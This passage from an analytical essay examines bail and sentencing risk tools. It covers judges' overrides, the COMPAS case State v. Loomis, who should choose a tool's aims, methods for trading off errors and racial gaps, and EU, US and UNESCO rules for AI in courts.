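The 70% overstates the tool's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that in 54% of cases decided without a recommendation, the judge granted a signature bond and the tool would have recommended one too. That figure excludes cases in which both would have chosen cash bail.

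The trial could also have missed a small effect. If each arm had about 945 cases and 30% of defendants had the outcome, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three or four percentage points. Following a tool that misclassified more defendants than the judges did might have made their decisions worse, so the null result isn't necessarily a failure on their part.

The tool decided no cases by itself in the Wisconsin trial, which made that comparison harder. The Utah data that Imai and colleagues used come from a later randomised trial of the PSA and allow a more credible estimate of how judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone would each perform.

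### Judges who override

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues studied judges' overrides of a bail algorithm, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge who thinks jail is more harmful than the tool's builders do will release more people even if she agrees with every score, so an override isn't necessarily a forecasting error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 90 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 90 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested. To estimate this for defendants she had detained, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

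On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of people at random. The researchers estimate that releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people whom judges released. But because the judges released 83% of defendants, releasing everybody would have raised total misconduct from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to about 15.

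The researchers also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool. Judges who predicted better than the tool also tended to be fairer, though they didn't eliminate the gap.

These judges had few chances to learn facts that the tool didn't use. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. Judges who hear more from both sides might make better-informed overrides.

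### Why judges depart from the tool

Some judges use relevant facts that the tool lacks. The judges who outperformed the mid-Atlantic tool treated its inputs much as their colleagues did, but they were less likely to release someone with an aggravating factor, such as posing a threat to a victim. They were also more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and less likely to require money bail. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than their colleagues did. If such a fact regularly improves decisions, the builders can add it to the formula or show it beside the score. They should leave rare facts to the judge, because the data will contain too few examples to learn from.

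Other overrides serve an aim that the tool omits, as when a Virginia judge spares a young man because she considers him less to blame. A more accurate score wouldn't change her mind. If the law treats youth as a reason for leniency, the specification should too, for example by not letting age raise a young person's score, even though the tool would then predict less well. The mid-Atlantic city's law, however, lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so the builders there have no reason to add youth as a separate ground for leniency. The screen could show judges a reminder of this limit.

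Judges also make mistakes. In the mid-Atlantic city, the less accurate judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while awaiting trial, the release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The less accurate judges were responsible for this fall, which was 10 points for non-white defendants.

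A builder who wants to reduce such mistakes could ask judges for a written reason whenever they detain someone with a low score, or have a second judge review the decision soon afterwards. Restricting the judges who override most often wouldn't work as well, because the more accurate judges overrode about as often as the others. Improving the formula wouldn't be enough if judges interpret the same score differently for different people. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises a 2020 study in which seeing risk information led judges to sentence poorer defendants more harshly, but not affluent defendants.

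Finally, judges may be protecting themselves from blame. If a judge releases someone against a tool's advice and that person then attacks somebody, the judge will look reckless, while a judge who followed the advice can point to it. Albright thinks Kentucky's lenient recommendations worked because they reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes.

Virginia's tool for sex offenders may have had a similar effect. It could only raise the upper end of the recommended range, by as much as 300%. Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply but sentences for rape fell. Their 2019 paper suggests that a low score may have given judges political cover for a lenient sentence. This hypothesis could explain how a tool designed only to lengthen sentences shortened some.

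Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Fear of blame can therefore make judges follow a tool more closely without making the public noticeably safer. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) warns that scores which misrepresent risk can also damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them. A judge worried about her reputation might then avoid relying on a score she can't defend.

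If judges override the tool mainly because they fear blame, its builders should consider which decisions its recommendations make easier to defend. Judges are already unlikely to be blamed for detaining someone. A tool that recommends release for low-risk people and makes no recommendation for others protects judges only when they release someone. If the tool also recommends detention, judges risk more blame for releasing anyone with a high score, even someone they have good reason to trust.

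A judge may also agree with a tool's recommendation but be unable to carry it out. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews about Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, found that judges' use of the tool depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes. If the nearest drug treatment is two hours away, a judge may send a low-risk defendant to jail whatever the tool recommends. The remedy then is to pay for treatment, or at least to have the tool recommend only what is available locally.

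### When is an override a correction?

A court can test some overrides against later events. Suppose the tool gives 50 people a 40% risk of rearrest and recommends detaining them, but judges release them. If the police rearrest 10 of them instead of the expected 20, the judges probably noticed something that the tool missed. This test works only if 40% is an accurate estimate for everyone with that score, not just for the people whom judges released in the past.

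Comparing those 50 people with low-risk defendants would be misleading. In the mid-Atlantic city, people released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk people released on its advice. That gap mostly shows that the scores have some predictive power, because a judge who ranked people exactly as the tool did, but accepted more risk, would produce a similar one.

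If a judge detains someone against the tool's advice, the court can't observe how that person would have behaved if released. The court can still compare strict judges with lenient ones, as Angelova and colleagues did, but this comparison requires many cases and may show that a judge's overrides are poor on average without showing which ones were wrong.

Rearrest figures also can't show whether a judge was right to override the tool for reasons of blame or mercy. One reasonable test is whether the law allows the judge's aim and whether she would apply it to others in the same position. Leniency towards young offenders in Virginia could pass this test, but leniency towards white defendants with high scores would fail unless the judges had another reason that they would also have applied to Black defendants.

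The same test applies to the 20 people in group B whom judges detained against the tool's advice. If all 20 had threatened witnesses, and the judges also detained everyone in group A who had done so, the unequal release rates may be right. If the judges detained them because they had no telephone, the tool's recommendations were probably better. To tell these cases apart, the court needs the judge's reason for each override, which she could record as a fact the tool lacked, a different aim or a suspected error in the data. Some judges will pick whichever reason sounds most respectable, so the court would have to check a sample of the reasons against the case files.

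### From scores to drafts

Many lawyers worry that judges will rely too much on machines, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence of this among judges who use risk tools, and Virginia's judges seem to have relied on theirs less over time. They also describe a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

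Officials who aren't judges may defer more to a tool's recommendations. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised American immigration officers on whom to detain. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released people. These officers largely accepted a change towards detention, whereas judges in Kentucky blocked most of a change towards release. The officers had supervisors, and the tool pushed them towards the decision for which they were less likely to be blamed.

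None of this evidence concerns judges who receive advice from a language model, so it is weak evidence of how they will treat a draft judgment. Rejecting a draft takes more work than disregarding a score, because the judge then has to write another draft. A draft also contains reasons she can use to defend the result, so it may protect her from criticism better than a score does. But she can find a mistake in an argument more easily than in a score, so a weak draft might persuade her less than a bare recommendation would.

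Before adopting a drafting tool, a court could measure how much its drafts influence judges' sentences. It could give 100 judges the same burglary file, half of them with a draft that imposes two years and half with an equally well-argued draft that imposes four. If the two groups' average sentences were two and a half years and three and a half years, the two-year difference between the drafts would have produced a one-year difference between the sentences. The court could then repeat the test with judges who write down a provisional sentence before opening the draft, to see whether that reduces the effect.

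## Who should settle these choices, and how?

Judges can change how a tool affects defendants, but other people have usually chosen its aims before any judge sees it. In Wisconsin, a company, a government department and a court each made some of the choices. The company, Northpointe, decided how COMPAS weighs its questions and kept the formula secret. In 2012 the state's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide assessment tool. Northpointe had designed it to help the department place, supervise and treat offenders, but judges also saw the scores in the reports they read before sentencing. In 2016 the state's highest court had to decide whether judges could use the scores.

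### State v. Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, began with a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report gave him high COMPAS scores for pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

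Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the information used to calculate the score. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, and he could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. But he couldn't find out how much each answer counted, so he had no way to show if the formula gave his arrests too much weight.

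The court allowed judges to consider the scores, within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not be the determinative factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. She must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must carry five warnings:

- The company has kept the formula secret.
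- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether they disproportionately class minority offenders as higher risk.
- Nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Two of the court's rules are hard to apply together. A judge may use a low score to divert an offender from prison, but may not use a score to decide whether he goes there. If two men bound for prison differ only in their scores, and the judge diverts the one with the low score, the other goes to prison because of his score. The warnings are also hard to apply. They call for caution but don't specify how far to discount a score, so after reading them one judge might ignore the score and another might rely on it as much as before.

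The court also took a position on equality without knowing how the tool worked. Loomis objected that COMPAS used his gender. He thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Because the formula was secret, nobody could check who was right. The court accepted the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. In effect, it chose equal accuracy for men and women over an identical formula for both, a choice that the builders of a bail tool also face.

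Loomis lost, largely because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She thought the court was wrong to refuse, without explanation, Northpointe's offer to file a brief. She would have required any judge who considers such a tool to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

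### Vendors, judges, legislatures and commissions

Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, knew more about it than anyone else involved. A vendor has the engineers and often the data, so it may be the first to notice when a formula stops working. But it also has a product to sell, and voters can't remove it from office. A county can cancel the contract, but it will struggle to tell whether it should if it can't see the formula. This is a reason to let the vendor fit the model but have someone else choose its aims and decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

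Judges have legal authority and see what happens to actual defendants, but they are limited as policymakers because a court answers the questions that parties bring. Loomis made a due process claim but no equal protection claim, so the court never ruled on whether equal protection allows a tool to use gender. No one asked it what level of risk should count as high, either. Leaving the choice to individual judges creates a different problem, since they differ widely in how readily they release similar people.

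Legislatures have the best claim to choose between safety and liberty on everyone's behalf. By 2016 several states had passed laws requiring courts to receive risk assessments, but such laws can leave the main choices to others. Ohio's law told the corrections department to select a single validated tool. That requirement leaves open whether the tool should predict all arrests or only those for violent crimes, and what threshold courts should apply. Legislators have a motive to be vague, because opponents could campaign against a vote to accept a certain number of extra assaults. Defendants are also an unpopular minority, and a majority may not care enough about their liberty.

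A sentencing commission is a public body that writes guidelines and studies how courts use them. It can hire statisticians, hold hearings and revise a tool every few years, which a legislature rarely has time to do. Its members are usually appointed, so voters can hold them to account only indirectly. Virginia sensibly had its legislature set the goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders, and its sentencing commission develop a tool with a cut-off score to meet that goal. Voters could see and dispute the goal, while choosing the score that matched it was a technical job. Judges then undid much of the plan, which is a reason to involve them earlier while still keeping the goal public.

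The public has the strongest claim to legitimacy but the least information. Most people have never had to compare a month in jail with a burglary, though the survey on liberty described earlier found that they can when asked carefully. Surveys also include people officials seldom hear from, such as those who have been in jail. But respondents are not responsible for the result, and someone else has to turn their answers into a threshold.

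No candidate does well on all three of legitimacy, expertise and accountability. The best arrangement is probably for a legislature to set the aims and prohibitions, and a commission to translate them into numbers and publish how it did so. The vendor would build to that specification, and judges could depart from it if they gave reasons.

### Three designs and six methods

Whoever has the authority still needs a method for choosing. Suppose the builders of a bail tool offer a county three versions of it. The figures are invented.

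| For every 1,000 defendants | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People jailed needlessly | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Offences by people released | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| Racial gap in false positive rates | 12 points | 4 points | 6 points |

The county could combine everything into **one weighted score**. It might count an offence as four times as bad as a needless detention, and each point of the racial gap as twice as bad. Design A then scores 100 + 240 + 24 = 364, B scores 384 and C scores 392, so A wins with the lowest total. If an offence counts twice as much as a needless detention, C wins with 232. If an offence counts four times as much and each point of the gap five times, B wins with 396. The method is consistent, and anybody who knows the weights can check the sum. But an official who sees only the totals can't tell that A's racial gap is three times B's, or that a small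 change in one weight would have reversed the result.

It could instead set **a fixed limit on one value and maximise another**. If the racial gap may not exceed five points, only B qualifies. C, with a gap of six points, is excluded even though it would jail half as many people needlessly as B. Under such a limit, a gap of five points doesn't count against a design at all, while a gap of six rules it out whatever its benefits. That makes sense for a right, such as the right not to be detained on a minor charge, but it is odd for a quantity that varies by degrees. The builders should at least report the best design that the limit excluded, so that others can see what was given up.

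With **a curve of options**, the builders discard any design that is worse than another in every respect, plot the rest, and let officials choose. Nobody has to give each value a numerical weight. However, officials can choose only among the designs the builders thought to build, and compare them only on the effects the builders thought to measure. If nobody counted lost jobs, the graph won't show them. A thin line on a graph also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. If the estimates of offences could be wrong by ten either way, the difference between 60 and 64 means very little.

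A county that relies on **public preferences** has to combine the views of people who disagree. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents think a serious assault is as bad as a month in jail, and 49 think it is as bad as ten years. If the county looks only at the median answer, a month, it will miss that almost half the respondents would find a tool built on that answer reckless. Voting directly on the designs can go wrong in another way. Suppose three council members care most about safety, racial equality and liberty respectively, and each ranks the designs by the matching row of the table.

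| Member's priority | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Racial equality | B | C | A |
| Liberty | C | A | B |

The council prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore pick the winner. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C, but if the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every problem of this kind while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

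The builders could pass the disagreement on to the judge by **showing several outputs side by side**. For a man with a 30% risk, her screen might show "detain" under a 25% threshold and "release" under a 40% threshold. She would then see that the answer depends on a value choice, which a single label would hide. But the builders still choose which thresholds to show, and adding a third might change her impression of where the middle lies. She can also pick whichever output suits a decision she has already made.

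Finally, the tool could report the 30% and **leave the value question to the judge**. Wisconsin's court came close to this when it let each sentencing judge decide what weight to give COMPAS. Someone still has to choose which outcome the 30% refers to, even though this method looks like the most modest one. It also hides the thresholds judges actually use, because one judge may detain at 20% and another at 50% without either having to record the number.

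A county could combine these methods, using limits for whatever it regards as a right and a curve for everything else. The council should agree on the order of voting before anyone knows which design that order favours.

### Berk's "politically acceptable" tool

Officials in one large American city settled some of these choices for a tool under development. Richard Berk and Ayya Elzarka had data on 300,000 people whom the city had arraigned, or brought before a magistrate soon after arrest. The tool had to forecast whether each would be arrested for a violent crime, for another crime, or not at all. Officials responsible for arraignments provisionally decided that all forecasting errors were equally bad. Some stakeholders wanted the violent category to include crimes such as child pornography, which need not involve an assault. The tool left out race, gender, education and marital status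 because stakeholders had concerns about fairness.

Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, start from the fact that no tool can satisfy every standard of fairness. People will keep disagreeing while courts decide thousands of cases, so Berk and Elzarka aim for a tool that is "politically acceptable". In a later version of the paper, they define this as a tool that enough stakeholders agree on. A city council, commission or advisory board might decide. Berk and Elzarka say the phrase has no deeper meaning and no necessary link to theories of justice.

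They first discarded records of all juvenile arrests and of arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion. Then they trained the tool only on data from white people and applied it to everyone. They reasoned that if the justice system favours white people, as critics often say, a tool that treats everyone as white should extend the same advantage to Black people.

The tool trained on white people's data made unequal forecasts, predicting a violent arrest for 9% of white people and 16% of Black people. Berk and Elzarka next replaced the number of serious earlier arrests on each Black person's record with its square root, so that nine arrests counted as three. The share of Black people predicted to have a violent arrest rose to 21%, perhaps because the tool had been trained on ordinary counts. Finally, they gave violent arrests less weight in the white training data, which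 lowered the forecasts to 3% for white people and 5% for Black people.

They think that remaining difference may be too small to matter for policy. The counts in their tables for the roughly 120,000 Black people in each test make the last step look less attractive.

| | White-trained tool | After giving violent arrests less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts of violence | 3,762 | 1,279 |
| Wrong forecasts of violence | 15,092 | 4,897 |
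| Violent arrests the tool missed | 9,809 | 12,208 |

The gap narrowed because the tool now predicted violence for hardly anyone, and it missed about nine in ten violent arrests. But the disparity grew as a ratio, with Black people going from about 1.6 times to twice as likely as white people to get a forecast of violence. The adjustment also undid the officials' decision about errors, cutting the number of wrong forecasts of violence for each violent arrest missed from about 1.5 to 0.4. The change was meant to improve racial equality, but it also moved the tool a long way from safety towards liberty, which the officials hadn't asked for.

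Berk and Elzarka got the result they call "remarkably fair" through ordinary training on both races, after discarding the minor and juvenile arrests but before trying the other adjustments. That tool forecast violence for 12% of each group. But about 10% of each group in that test were arrested for violence, whereas the rates in the full data were 7% for white people and 11% for Black people. The test included about 48,000 white people, too many for chance to explain the difference. The researchers may have separated the groups incorrectly, in which case we can't learn anything about race from the equal forecasts.

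Treating everybody as white could also overstate Black people's risk if the police are harsher on them, which is the opposite of what the method's critics were promised. Suppose the police make an arrest for one in four offences by white people and one in two by Black people. A white man with two arrests has then typically committed eight offences, and a Black man with two arrests has typically committed four. A tool trained on white people will estimate eight offences for both men.

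Berk and Elzarka themselves raise the objection that discounting violent arrests discounts the harm to the people who were attacked. The city had more than 350 homicides in 2018, and 92% of the victims were African American. A stakeholder group that included defence lawyers and campaigners but no bereaved families might accept a tool that those families would reject. The group's decision therefore depends greatly on who takes part, which Berk and Elzarka leave open.

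They also adjust for charges of bias "regardless of whether such claims are true". Agreement may require this, and they are right that courts can't wait for a perfect tool. But if evidence doesn't limit the adjustments, the tool will reflect the views of whichever group has the most influence that year. Acceptance is a good reason to use a tool, but a much weaker reason to think it treats people justly.

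### Winter's case for explicit options

Disputes like this might go better if everybody could see what each option would do. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, argues that AI can make this possible. Citizens in a democracy need information to take part in politics, and he thinks this includes information about the options that officials rejected. Researchers can rerun a model with different priorities and compare the results, which nobody can do with a city's judges. Winter uses the New York bail simulations as his example.

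| Instruction to the model | Simulated result, compared with the judges |
|---|---|
| Jail the same share of people | Up to 24.7% less crime |
| Jail the same share, and release every race at the same rate | 23% less crime |
| Allow the same amount of crime | 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics in jail |

A voter who compares the first two rows can see that equal release rates would shrink the reduction in crime by less than two percentage points. Most public debates about bail give voters less information than this. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, and under less favourable assumptions about detained people the 24.7% reduction falls to 14.4%. The difference between the two rows may be more reliable than either figure, since the same assumptions affect both.

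Winter knows that officials don't always want such clarity. He quotes Horst Seehofer, a German interior minister, who said "you have to make laws complicated" and later explained he was being slightly ironic. Winter expects AI to make this kind of concealment harder. That seems right only if people outside the government can run the model or see its results. Northpointe never had to publish a table like this one, and Winter finds the secrecy of COMPAS troubling for democracy.

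He goes further and concludes that seeing the trade-offs behind the rules might be even more important than having explanations of individual judgments. His reasons are that a judge's written explanation may not describe what actually led to the decision, and that few laypeople can follow it. He may be right about voters, but a graph of crime and jailing rates doesn't tell a burglar why he got four years instead of two, or give him grounds for appeal. A court can also publish both the trade-offs and the explanations, so it isn't clear why anyone would need to rank them.

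### Values that won't fit on one scale

A deeper objection is that some values have no common measure. Joseph Raz wrote about this problem, which philosophers call incommensurability. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

A council member choosing between designs A and C might be in this position. A would jail 40 more people needlessly, and C would lead to 20 more offences. Leaving race aside, she thinks neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any slight improvement to C would make it better than A, such as cutting its needless detentions from 60 to 59. She considers that version and still can't say it is better. If her judgment is sound, no error-cost ratio represents it, and a weighted score would make her values look more precise than they are.

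She may simply be unsure of a ratio that lies somewhere between one and four. If so, more thought or better information would help her work it out. She would find it hard to tell which of the two conditions she is in.

Even if some values are incommensurable, that is a stronger objection to the weighted score than to Winter. A curve shows offences and needless detentions in their own units, so nobody has to convert one into the other. The council member can choose C because she wants the county to be a place that errs towards release. By voting for C, she accepts 20 extra offences to avoid 40 needless detentions in this case, but she doesn't commit to that rate for every future decision.

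The objection has more force when a value doesn't come in quantities. A graph could show the share of defendants who got a proper hearing, but someone who regards a hearing as a right will consider 95% a failure. The same goes for the view, discussed earlier, that the state may never jail a responsible adult just to prevent a future crime. Anyone who graphs a right as something to have more or less of has already rejected these views. A county that accepts such a right should exclude every design that violates it before drawing the curve. People will still disagree about which rights to treat this way, especially those that depend on a contested idea such as the rule of law.

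### What European law already requires

The law has already made some of these choices. The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. The reasons, set out in Recital 61 of the Act, include the possible effect on the right to a fair trial and the dangers of bias, error and opacity. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

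Those requirements don't apply to courts yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this category. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already in use on the starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a drafting tool today could therefore use it unchanged for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

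On 19 May 2026, the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk, even for small claims, and so is one that analyses the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply. Systems that transcribe hearings or assign cases to judges by workload are not high-risk. A system that checks a judge's finished draft for factual points she overlooked is also exempt, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. This exemption gives courts a reason to use AI after the judge has reasoned through the case instead of before.

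The Service Desk also excludes systems that build a chronology from the evidence, on the grounds that they organise material without evaluating it. That reasoning is doubtful, because if the program omits the day a defendant told the police about threats, the judge may see his later violence differently.

The EU AI Act is stricter about scores that predict how a defendant will behave. Under Article 6, a system in one of the listed high-risk areas can't claim an exemption if it profiles people. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It is less clear how far the ban applies to a score like COMPAS, which also counts a person's criminal record.

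The Act mostly regulates how builders and courts work, and leaves the hardest value choices to them. For example, the Omnibus lets courts process sensitive data such as race, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. A court could find this way that a tool's error rates differ between groups, but the Act doesn't specify whether the court should equalise those rates or keep the scores calibrated.

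### American equality law and UNESCO's guidelines

American law addresses remedies for racial disparity more than the disparity itself. Separate detention thresholds for each race would probably face strict scrutiny, and Winter observes that direct discrimination by race rarely passes it. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions makes an exception for bail less likely. Of the steps that Berk and Elzarka tried, dropping minor arrests from everyone's record would probably survive a legal challenge. Taking the square root of Black people's arrests alone is the sort of rule that courts strike down. Training on white people only is harder to classify, because it uses race to build the formula but then applies the same formula to everyone.

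However, the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a policy doesn't violate the Constitution merely because it burdens one race more than another. A challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose. A county can therefore use one threshold for everyone without violating the Constitution, even if the tool wrongly flags Black defendants at twice the rate.

Federal regulations used to add some protection against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which cover recipients of its funding. Neither step stops a county from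 measuring racial gaps or choosing the race-neutral design with the smallest gap, but a county that doesn't measure the gaps now has less reason to fear a federal investigation.

In 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published nonbinding guidelines for using AI in courts and tribunals. UNESCO advises courts to protect human rights, keep humans in charge of decisions, and use systems that people can explain and audit. It also recommends that several kinds of stakeholder share in governing these systems, which would rule out leaving everything to a vendor. A county could follow all of this advice and still adopt design A, B or C.
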